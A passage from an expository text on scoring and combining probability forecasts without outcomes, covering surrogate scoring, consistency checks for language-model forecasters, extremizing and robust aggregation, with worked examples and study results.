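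In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the idea to long-range questions that year by asking its 169 participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Because they shared this error, scoring each group against the other could not have exposed it. If the long-range forecasts share it too, nobody will be able to check for decades.

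### Correcting for the errors in a peer's report

Peer prediction methods reward people by comparing their reports. Reciprocal scoring, one such method, treats the other team's answer as if it were correct. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, instead estimate how often peers are wrong and adjust the score accordingly.

Suppose a peer gives a yes-or-no report on whether the event occurs. Let e₁ be the chance that the peer says no when it occurs, and e₀ the chance that the peer says yes when it doesn't. Let L₁ and L₀ be the losses the forecaster would receive under an ordinary proper score if the event did or didn't occur. The surrogate score is

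- [(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says yes,
- [(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says no.

For example, a forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose the peer misses 20% of rainy days and wrongly reports rain on 10% of dry ones. The surrogate score is then −0.131 when the peer reports rain and 0.726 when the peer reports dry weather. It averages exactly 0.04 on rainy days, when the peer reports rain 80% of the time, and exactly 0.64 on dry days, when the peer reports rain 10% of the time. Forecasters therefore still score best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If they were scored directly against the peer's reports, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 80% would do best by reporting 66%, the chance that this peer reports rain.

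The correction makes individual scores noisier, especially when peers know little. If the peer were wrong 45% of the time on both kinds of day, the same 80% forecast would score either −2.66 or 3.34, and average scores would be useful only over a great many questions.

Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so Liu and Chen infer them from how often peers agree. Let c₁ be the share of events to which one randomly chosen peer says yes, and let c₂ and c₃ be the shares to which two and three such peers all say yes. If x is the chance that a peer says yes to an event that occurs, and w is the chance that a peer says yes to one that doesn't, then

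x + w = (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²)
xw = (c₁c₃ − c₂²) / (c₂ − c₁²).

Suppose the three shares are 31%, 19.9% and 15.43%. Two peers with unrelated reports would both say yes to only 9.6% of events, so the extra agreement suggests they know something. The formulas give a sum of 0.9 and a product of 0.08, so the two chances are 0.8 and 0.1. These match the error rates in the rain example and imply that 30% of the events occur. The organiser must also know whether more or less than half of the events occur, because the same data could come from a world where 70% of them occur and peers usually report the opposite of the truth.

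Two assumptions make this possible, as Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) explain in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*. The events must be independent and similar enough for the same error rates to apply to all of them. Also, once an event's outcome is fixed, one peer's error must not make another's more likely. This second assumption fails if all the peers copy the same newspaper and it is sometimes wrong. If the newspaper says yes to 31% of events, all three shares are 31%. The formulas then give chances of 1 and 0, as if the peers were never wrong, however unreliable the newspaper is. Liu and Chen's method can detect peers who give the same answer to every question, but not peers who all copy a source whose answers vary.

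Liu and Chen compared estimated and true error rates on seven sets of human judgements, on subjects such as US state capitals, art prices and skin lesions. Most estimates were close, but none was higher than the true rate. For skin lesions, the estimates were 13% and 29%, and the true rates were 29% and 43%. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, because they make peers look more reliable than they are. The surrogate scores still came close to the true Brier scores, including in a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants.

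Wang and colleagues used five peer prediction methods on 14 sets of forecasts to pick out the apparently best forecasters before any outcomes were known, then averaged those people's forecasts. These averages were more accurate than the results of four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, and the choice among the five methods made little difference. They could check this because the questions had outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied surrogate scoring to predictions about whether scientific findings would replicate, and acknowledged that little could be said about whether it had found the real experts without the true answers.

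### Checking a forecaster's answers against one another

A single forecaster's answers can be checked against each other, because inconsistent answers can't all be right. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked AI models for separate forecasts on logically related questions and tested whether the answers obeyed the laws of probability. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

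Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. In Paleka and colleagues' scheme, the model's forecasts are the opening prices in a market. A trader who moves a price from r to s earns ln(s/r) if that event occurs and ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't. Moving both prices to 50% loses 0.182 on the winning party and earns 0.223 on the losing one, so the trader makes 0.041 whoever wins. For any forecast p of an event and forecast n of its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

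−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, the profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 percentage points, but the profit is 0.057 because small differences matter more near 0% and 100%.

They applied ten checks to forecasting systems built on eight models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from news articles and the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. All had resolved, so it was possible to see whether the systems with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. The table shows six of the checks, where P and Q are the forecasts for two events.

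| Check | Requirement | Does 50% for everything pass? | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same forecast when reworded | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Both events | "P and Q" no higher than P or Q, and no lower than P + Q − 1 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Either event | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
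| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional chain | The same for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the negation check, the paraphrase check, and a check on how evidence changes a forecast. By the same arithmetic, this forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. On the news questions, the three checks it fails are the ones most closely related to accuracy.

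The combined correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 in the table. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random variation in the forecasts, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The comparison also covered only a limited number of systems.

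A perfect result on all ten checks would show only that a forecaster is coherent, and as Kadane said, coherence does not guarantee much. C could pass by giving a 50% chance of rain on Monday, a 25% chance of rain on both Monday and Tuesday, and a 50% chance of rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday.

Making forecasts more consistent does not reliably make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent ones that a trader would bet on. This reduced violations of the checks the system corrected for, but did not reliably improve its Brier score or its results on other checks. The checks may be more useful for finding bad forecasts than for improving them. They can be used before outcomes are known, and Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028.

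### Training on the spread of human forecasts

A consistency check can show that a model contradicts itself, but not which of its answers is wrong. Human forecasts can at least provide a target. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, used both outcomes and human forecasts to train a small language model to adjust the forecasts of larger ones. All their questions had resolved, so the results also show whether learning to match people helps a model predict events.

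Dai and colleagues' Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator takes a question and another model's forecast, and produces a range of possible probabilities. It represents this range with beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 controlled by two numbers, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the adjusted forecast. For example, α = 3 and β = 2 give a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while α = 30 and β = 20 give the same mean but a standard deviation of 7 points. A single outcome can't distinguish between the two, because the chance of a yes is 60% under both. The calibrator is therefore also trained to match the spread of human forecasts. It combines five beta distributions to allow for divided opinion.

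They collected 11,355 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and tested the calibrator on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. For Metaculus, the spread is the disagreement among users. Polymarket supplies only prices, so its spread is how much the price moved between the market's opening and closing.

| Forecasts on the test questions | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
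|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, unadjusted | 0.146 | 0.104 |
| Adjusted by isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.036 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| Average human forecast | 0.061 | 0.055 |

Most of the improvement came from better calibration, and isotonic regression achieved most of it without any human forecasts. Since 83% of the test questions resolved as no, a constant forecast of 17% would have scored about 0.141. Claude's original forecasts scored worse than that, and the adjusted ones scored only modestly better. The human average was far more accurate than the calibrator, even though its calibration error was higher. But it had the advantage of including prices from late in a market's life, when people knew more, while the calibrator looked up no new information.

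The calibrator did do better than isotonic regression on unfamiliar questions. On 3,208 questions from another betting site, Kalshi, it improved the Brier score of the model Qwen3-32B from 0.238 to 0.228, while isotonic regression worsened it slightly to 0.244. The width of the calibrator's range also predicted its errors better than a model's stated confidence did. Part of this second advantage may be automatic, because the ranges tend to be widest for forecasts near 50%, which also tend to have the worst Brier scores.

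Training the calibrator to match human forecasts worked about as well as training it on outcomes. In a separate comparison with Claude's forecasts, the calibrator scored 0.127 when trained only on outcomes, 0.125 when trained only on human forecasts, and 0.126 when trained on both. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The similar scores suggest that human forecasts can replace outcomes in training when questions have no outcomes. But these people were good forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions, and nobody can check forecasters' accuracy on questions that never resolve.

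Dai and colleagues also tested what happens when the human forecasts are systematically wrong. Adding 10 percentage points to every human forecast in the training data worsened the calibrator's Brier score from 0.126 to 0.137. Moving every human forecast halfway toward 50% worsened it to 0.157, a worse score than Claude's forecasts got without calibration. In both tests the calibrator was also trained on the true outcomes, but they weren't enough to correct the error.

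## Combining calibrated forecasts

People who have several forecasts of the same event usually want a single number. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) recall looking up the chance of rain in Tel Aviv on a Friday in January. One weather service gave 60%, another 77% and a third 90%. The table shows the results of applying common rules to these forecasts.

| Rule | How it works | Aggregate |
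|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the forecasts and divide by three | 75.7% |
| Weighted mean | Here, half the weight on 77% and a quarter on each of the others | 76.0% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 77.0% |
| Mean of log-odds | Average ln(p/(1 − p)), then convert back to a probability | 78.1% |
| Extremized mean of log-odds | Multiply that average by a factor, here 1.5, before converting back | 87.1% |

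Statisticians call a mean, weighted or not, a linear pool. The mean of log-odds is equivalent to a normalised geometric mean. The geometric mean of the three chances of rain is 74.64%, and that of the three chances of dry weather is 20.95%. Scaling the two to add up to 100% gives 78.1% for rain. The mean of log-odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than the ordinary mean does. For forecasts of 50% and 99%, the ordinary mean is 74.5%, while the mean of log-odds gives 90.9%. A single forecast of 0% would force the aggregate to 0%, so researchers usually replace 0% and 100% with numbers such as 0.1% and 99.9%.

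The first four rules always give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the extremized rule can give one outside that range, which is sometimes appropriate.

### Two forecasters who both say 80%

Suppose an event occurs half the time, and two forecasters each have a signal that is right 80% of the time. Each says 80% when their signal points to the event and 20% when it doesn't, so both are calibrated. Today both say 80%.

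If the signals are independent given the outcome, both point to the event 64% of the time when it occurs and 4% of the time when it doesn't. The right aggregate is therefore 64/68, or 94%. But if the second forecaster copied the first, there is only one signal and the right aggregate is 80%. The reports are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both.

The next table shows how much a wrong guess worsens the Brier score. It compares the long-run scores of three possible responses when both forecasters say 80%. Each is paired with its mirror image when both say 20% and a forecast of 50% when they disagree.

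| Aggregate when both say 80% | Independent signals | Copied signal |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as given by the mean, median and mean of log-odds | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| 86% | 0.122 | 0.163 |
| 94% | 0.118 | 0.180 |

The middle row is the best choice for someone who starts out thinking copying and independence are equally likely. Its value is slightly below 87%, the midpoint between the two right answers, because copiers agree more often, so agreement is a sign of copying.

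Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, make the same point with the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a toss of it come up heads. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same toss, the right aggregate is also 2/3, and if they saw different tosses, it is 4/5.

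The base rate matters as well. If n forecasters have signals that are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule gives

odds of the event = product of the forecasters' odds / (base-rate odds)ⁿ⁻¹.

A probability of 80% means odds of 4, and a base rate of 50% means odds of 1, so two forecasts of 80% give odds of 4 × 4 / 1 = 16, or 94%. If the base rate were 80%, the same two forecasts would give odds of 16/4, which is 80% again, because neither forecaster has learned anything beyond the base rate. If the base rate were 90%, the odds would be 16/9, or 64%. The right aggregate would be lower than either forecast because both forecasters would have found evidence against the event. Extremizing should therefore move an aggregate away from the base rate, even when that moves it toward 50%.

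### Why the mean is underconfident

In the example with independent signals, the event occurs 94% of the time when the mean of the forecasts is 80%. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved more generally, in *Combining probability forecasts*, that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ is never calibrated.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Y be the outcome, pᵢ the forecast of forecaster i, P the mean of the forecasts, and E the long-run average. If forecaster i is calibrated, the event occurs on a share pᵢ of the occasions when they say pᵢ, so

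E(Ypᵢ) = E(pᵢ²).

If the mean were calibrated too, E(YP) would equal E(P²). But E(YP) is the average of the E(Ypᵢ), and therefore of the E(pᵢ²). The average of several squares exceeds the square of their average by the spread of the numbers, so

E(YP) = E(P²) + E(D),

where D is the average of (pᵢ − P)², a measure of how much the forecasters disagree. D is zero only when they all agree, so E(YP) is larger than E(P²) and the mean can't be calibrated. The same argument works for any fixed positive weights.

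The proof also shows that the mean is underconfident. Because the mean is right on average, an excess in E(YP) implies that the frequency of events tends to be above the mean when the mean is high and below it when the mean is low.

Disagreement nevertheless makes the mean more accurate. In the example, each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.160, and the mean scores 0.131. The improvement equals the average disagreement D, which is 0.0288. If the mean were calibrated, its expected score would be 0.189, the average of P(1 − P). Its actual score is better by 0.0576, and this gap, which measures the mean's underconfidence, is twice the average disagreement. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that underconfidence equals twice the expected disagreement for a family of scoring rules.

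The mean does well in practice despite this flaw, partly because real forecasters are often overconfident. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that averaging also tends to widen forecasts of quantities such as temperatures and stock returns, which helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Suppose the two forecasters with independent signals exaggerate and say 90% or 10%. Each is overconfident, because only 80% of the events they call 90% likely occur. But when both say 90%, the event occurs 94% of the time, so their mean of 90% is slightly underconfident. If one of them copied the other, averaging would not reduce their overconfidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, reports that the average can remain overconfident when overconfident experts are too alike, a risk that also applies to AI models with correlated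 errors.

Other rules that stay between the forecasts do not solve the problem. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, shows that if forecasters are calibrated and have finite information, no rule can use everything their forecasts reveal if its answer always lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they differ. In practice, this includes the median and the mean of log-odds. For example, suppose one doctor sees only a patient's scan, another sees only a blood test, and each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would presumably be more confident, but all of these rules give 90%.

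Satopää traces the mean's underconfidence to private evidence. When ten forecasters' evidence can simply be added together, the mean of their forecasts gives full weight to what all ten know but only a tenth of that to what only one knows. This suggests averages should work best when most of the evidence is shared. At a country fair in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox they could all see, and their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

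Ranjan and Gneiting propose averaging the forecasts and then recalibrating the mean with an S-shaped curve fitted to past outcomes. One such curve replaces P with 3P² − 2P³, which turns 80% into about 90% and 20% into about 10%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Recalibrating the individual forecasts before averaging them would not be enough, because the theorem applies even when they are perfectly calibrated.

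### How much to extremize

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) offers two explanations for underconfident averages. The first is that random errors pull the mean toward the middle because the probability scale has ends. Someone whose evidence supports 98%, for example, can err upward by only 2 percentage points but downward by many more. The median largely avoids this problem. The second is that forecasters stay away from 0% and 100% because they know their evidence is incomplete, even though the rest of the group may have the evidence they lack. This affects the median too.

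An organiser with past outcomes can estimate how much extremizing works best. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) does this with a single factor that multiplies the mean log-odds. The method performed well on geopolitical forecasts by more than 1,300 people. But an organiser can know which factor worked on old questions without knowing why the forecasts needed it, or whether a different group would need the same one.

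Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar explain the factor by how much forecasters' knowledge overlaps. In their partial-information framework, calibrated forecasters differ only because they use different evidence. As in the model of bias, information and noise, an event occurs if all the evidence for and against it adds up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees part of this evidence and reports the correct probability given that part.

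Suppose that each of n forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, and that any two of them have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The best aggregate of their forecasts is then

The combined forecast is Φ(α × average of Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)), where α = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ) and γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve (0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%), and Φ converts it back. The factor α is the amount of extremizing. One can think of γ as the effective number of forecasters, since it equals n when they share no evidence and 1 when they share all of it.

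Two forecasters both say 80% after each sees 30% of the pool of evidence. The aggregate is 80% if they saw the same evidence, 89% if they share half of their evidence, and 99% if they share none. The 99% is higher than the 94% in the earlier example because forecasters with separate evidence agree less often than two people whose signals both track the outcome, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Extremizing should also increase with the amount of evidence each forecaster has. Two 80% forecasts with no shared evidence combine to 96% if each forecaster saw a tenth of the pool, but to 100% if each saw half, because together they have seen all the evidence that determines the outcome.

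An organiser can estimate δ and λ without knowing any outcomes because, under the model, better-informed people make forecasts further from 50%, and people with more evidence in common make more similar forecasts. Satopää and his co-authors tried this on 44 superforecasters who answered 123 questions in a geopolitical tournament, treating each question separately.

| Rule | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
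|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Mean of positions on the normal curve | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

The model did best on every measure, though the differences are small for a sample of 123 questions. It assumes a base rate of 50%, but only 23 of the events occurred. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from pushing low forecasts lower on questions that mostly resolved as no.

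A later version fixes this by estimating a base rate for each question, and lets each forecaster have a different amount of evidence. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, tested it on 100 active members of the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament. The model's root-mean-square error was lower than that of the mean of log-odds by about 2% for forecasts made 90 to 120 days before a question was due to resolve, about 17% for those made 60 to 90 days before, and 21% for those made 30 to 60 days before. Since the Brier score is the square of this error, a 21% reduction corresponds to a Brier score about 38% lower. With more than about 30 forecasters, the ordinary averages stopped improving but the model kept improving. However, each comparison used at most 60 questions, and many forecasts were missing.

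The estimates of who knew what also seem plausible. The estimated average share of the evidence was 0.80 for superforecasters, 0.50 for members of ordinary teams and 0.47 for people working alone. Two superforecasters on the same team had relatively high overlap in their evidence. Team members share what they find, so each forecast already reflects most of what the group knows. This would explain why the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar had noted.

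Forecasts differ because people make random mistakes, as well as because they have different evidence. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied their model of bias, information and noise to geopolitical forecasts. They found that simple averages help almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information. In the partial-information model, when forecasters have different amounts of evidence, extremizing the aggregate slightly (pushing it away from 50%) is more likely to improve it than to worsen it, but on any one question the best adjustment may be toward 50%.

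### Guarantees for a single question

Someone who meets two experts for the first time has no record from which to estimate how much their evidence overlaps. Arieli and colleagues ask how well such a person can combine the two forecasts in the worst case. They compare the combined forecast with that of someone who has all the experts' evidence and knows how to interpret it. The regret is the expected difference between the Brier scores of these two forecasts, which equals the expected squared distance between them. The table gives the lowest worst-case regret that any rule can achieve.

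| What the aggregator knows | Lowest guaranteed regret | Rule that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about two experts' evidence | 0.25 | Always say 50% |
| One of two experts knows everything the other knows | 0.0225 | Weighted mean that favours the more extreme forecast |
| Two experts' signals are independent given the outcome | Between 0.0225 and 0.0250 | Bayes' rule with a guessed base rate (for 0.0250) |
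| The same for a very large number of similar experts | Close to 0.25 | Always say 50% |

The first row follows from a simple example. Someone tosses two fair coins and asks two experts for the probability that the coins land differently. Each expert sees one coin and correctly says 50%. Together the experts know the answer, but someone who sees only their forecasts can do no better than say 50% too.

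Knowing that one expert has all of the other's evidence helps a great deal, even without knowing which one it is. The plain mean has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, reached when one expert knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the outcome. The mean is then 25% or 75%, when it should be 0% or 100%. Always following the more extreme expert has a higher worst-case regret, at least 0.071, because the less-informed expert's forecast can be the more extreme one, as when extra evidence moves the other expert from 20% to 70%. The best rule weights each forecast p by 1/(p(1 − p)) and softens the weights when the forecasts are far apart. For forecasts of 50% and 80%, it gives 68%, compared with 65% for the mean.

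For independent signals, Arieli and colleagues suggest using the mean of the two forecasts as a guess at the base rate and then applying Bayes' rule. Forecasts of 60% and 90% give a base rate of 75% and an aggregate of 82%. Two forecasts of 80% give a base rate and an aggregate of 80%. The aggregate in the earlier example was 94% only because the base rate was known to be 50%. Using the mean guarantees a regret of at most 0.0260, and a slightly different guess at the base rate lowers that bound to 0.0250.

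A large crowd doesn't make up for not knowing the base rate. Suppose three quarters of a large crowd say 75% and the rest say 25%. If the base rate is 50%, independent signals produce this pattern only when the event is going to occur, but if the base rate is 70%, they produce it only when the event is not going to occur. Someone who knew the base rate could tell the two cases apart, whereas adding more experts would only confirm the same proportions. Arieli and colleagues extend this example to prove that the guaranteed regret approaches 0.25 as the crowd grows, though their formula gives a regret above zero only for crowds of roughly a thousand or more.

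Researchers have since used computers to search for better rules. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) gives an efficient method for finding nearly optimal rules for independent signals, under some restrictions. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) also studies independent signals.

### What calibrated forecasts imply together

A record of many forecasts can reveal more, even without outcomes, if the forecasters are known to be calibrated. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, imagine two forecasters who always give the chance of rain as either 1/3 or 2/3, over days divided into three equal periods.

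| Period | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Mean | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Calibration alone determines the last column. The second forecaster says 2/3 only in the first period, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. The first forecaster says 1/3 throughout the first two periods, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days in total. The first period already accounts for all of that rain, so the middle period must be dry. The same reasoning gives 2/3 for the last period.

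The base rate here is 4/9, and moving the mean four times as far from it gives the right frequency in every period. Extremizing the mean away from 50% would not give these frequencies, because it would leave the forecasts of 1/2 unchanged.

The trader with the outdoor stall, who makes $100 on a dry day and loses $100 on a rainy one, would benefit from seeing both forecasts. Over 90 days, if the trader follows either forecaster alone, the stall opens on 60 days and makes $2,000. If the trader opens only when both forecasters give a 1/3 chance of rain, the stall opens on 30 days, all of them dry, and makes $3,000.

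Calibration usually narrows the possibilities without settling them. Suppose the two forecasters who say 80% or 20% are forecasting rain, with independent signals. Over 100 days, both say 80% on 34 days, both say 20% on 34 days, and they disagree on 32, with each of them giving the higher forecast on 16. Someone who sees only these reports, and knows that both forecasters are calibrated, can reason as follows:

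- The first forecaster says 80% on 50 days, so 40 of those are rainy. At most 34 of the 40 can be days when both say 80%, so at least 6 are days when the second says 20%.
- The second forecaster says 20% on 50 days, so only 10 of those are rainy. Between 6 and 10 of the 16 days when the first says 80% and the second says 20% are therefore rainy.
- That leaves between 30 and 34 rainy days among the 34 when both say 80%.

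The chance of rain when both say 80% is therefore between 88% and 100%. If one forecaster had copied the other, they would never have disagreed, and the chance would be exactly 80%. We can therefore tell the two cases apart using a record of forecasts, but not from a single pair of reports.

Guo and colleagues apply this reasoning to decision-making. A decision rule chooses an action, possibly at random, for each combination of forecasts. A rule's worst case is the set of rain frequencies that gives it the lowest payoff while keeping every forecaster calibrated. The max-min benchmark is the highest payoff that any rule can guarantee in its worst case.

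Suppose a cautious trader makes $15 on a dry day and loses $85 on a rainy one, and so should open only if the chance of rain is below 15%. Neither forecaster ever says less than 20%, so a trader who follows only one of them never opens. But when both say 20%, at most 4 of the 34 days are rainy. The trader can open on those days and make at least $110, which is the max-min benchmark. Someone who knew that the signals were independent would expect only 2 rainy days and a profit of $310. Another trader, who makes $10 on a dry day and loses $90 on a rainy one, could lose $60 by opening on the same days. Under the max-min rule, this trader stays home, although the expected profit with independent signals is $140.

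Guo and colleagues prove that, with perfectly calibrated forecasters, the max-min benchmark is at least the payoff from following the best single forecaster, and at most the payoff someone could expect if they knew the base rate and how the signals arise. If the stated probabilities can be off by up to 5 percentage points, the benchmark may fall below the best single forecaster's payoff, but by no more than a fifth of the largest possible daily payoff.

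A computer can find the benchmark by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear formula subject to linear constraints. Calibration puts linear constraints on the rain frequencies, and the payoff of a fixed rule is linear in them, so finding that rule's lowest payoff is a linear program. This minimisation has a matching maximisation, called its dual, with the same value. Replacing the minimisation with its dual lets the computer find the best rule by solving one large maximisation. The number of combinations can make this difficult, since ten forecasters who each use ten numbers can produce ten billion of them.

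The trader must also learn how often each combination occurs. If the combinations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the trader can use the frequencies so far to solve a slightly relaxed version of the program each day, then act on the solution. Guo and colleagues prove that, with perfect calibration, the total shortfall from the benchmark grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of days. The trader never needs to see the weather or its own earnings, but someone has to know that the forecasters are calibrated over the same period, and checking that requires outcomes.

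The method can fail if the pattern of forecasts changes. Suppose someone earns one point for each correct guess about rain, and both forecasters say 50% every day for the first third of the record. In the second third, one forecaster still says 50% while the other says 0% or 100%, and in the final third they swap roles. Calibration implies that every day in the first third was rainy if the forecasts other than 50% are all 0%, and dry if they are all 100%. Nobody can tell these two cases apart during the first third, so in one of them any method must fall short of the benchmark by at least a sixth of a point per day, averaged over the whole record.

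This obstacle disappears if the trader sees each day's weather after deciding. The trader can then learn the best action for each combination of forecasts separately, whether or not the forecasters are calibrated. The total shortfall from the best fixed rule again grows with the square root of the number of days, but it also grows with the square root of the number of combinations, so adding forecasters can make learning much slower.

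## What happens when AI forecasts are combined

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. But 31 questions are only enough to detect large differences. If the difference between two crowds' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question, their average scores must differ by about 0.07 to be statistically distinguishable. For comparison, the average scores of A, who knows yesterday's weather, and C, who always says 50%, differ by 0.09.

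Douven (2026) adds in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the people were volunteers without special expertise, and that Schoenegger's team tried only one rule, the median. Later studies have used more questions and better rules, and they confirm that combining AI forecasts can help. But much of the gain seems to come from correcting errors that the models share.

### Fifteen models without access to news

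Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, where people bet play money. Five were small models run locally, and ten were cloud models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None could search the internet. A model's training data may include the outcomes of questions that resolved before the data ended, so the main comparison uses 94 "clean" questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, which is later than any of the models' training data.

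Two of the rules for combining the forecasts, a logistic regression and a neural network, were trained on 160 older questions. The logistic regression gives each model a fixed weight, while the neural network can also respond to particular combinations of forecasts.

| Rule | Brier score on the 94 clean questions |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
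| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Both learned rules beat every individual model, but only logistic regression beat a constant forecast of 50%, and only slightly. The mean did no better than chance at ranking the events that happened above those that didn't. Since 44 of the 94 events occurred, the uncertainty term in the Murphy decomposition is 0.249, so the mean's score must include a calibration error of at least 0.064. The models' forecasts were confident but contained almost no useful information. The mean of log-odds, which gives the most confident models extra influence, did even worse than the median.

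Douven attributes the success of the learned rules to diversity, meaning that different models make different errors. Logistic regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less like the others'. The rank correlation was 0.48, but with only 15 models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The weights were almost unrelated to how accurate each model was.

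Another, simpler explanation for most of the gain is that the combining methods moved forecasts toward 50%. Douven used a search program to look for short formulas that imitate the neural network. One of them gives the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is Gemini Pro's forecast minus Claude Haiku's. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as good as logistic regression. Since d lies between −1 and 1, the formula always gives a probability between 27% and 73%. If Gemini Pro forecasts 90% and Claude Haiku forecasts 60%, it gives 57%. Always forecasting 50% would achieve nine tenths of the formula's improvement over the mean, so recalibrating the mean might have worked nearly as well.

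The gap between large and small models was also narrower on the clean questions. On the 208 questions that Douven collected first, most of which had resolved earlier, the mean of the ten cloud models scored 0.254 and the mean of the five small ones scored 0.345, which is 35.8% worse. On the clean questions, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, a difference of 8.9%. Douven concludes that much of the cloud models' apparent advantage came from knowing the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, but for only 44% of those that resolved later. The gap may be wider when models can read the news, because stronger models made better use of the same research in the tests by Bosse and colleagues.

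Douven also compared the models with Manifold's prices on the 208 questions. The mean of the models scored 0.266, against 0.132 for prices in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, and 0.098 for closing prices. But about three quarters of the questions had resolved by then, so most of the August prices were closing prices too. This problem is smaller for GPT-5.4, because its training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had resolved. It scored 0.347, against 0.204 for market prices from that time.

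### Two weaker models against a stronger one

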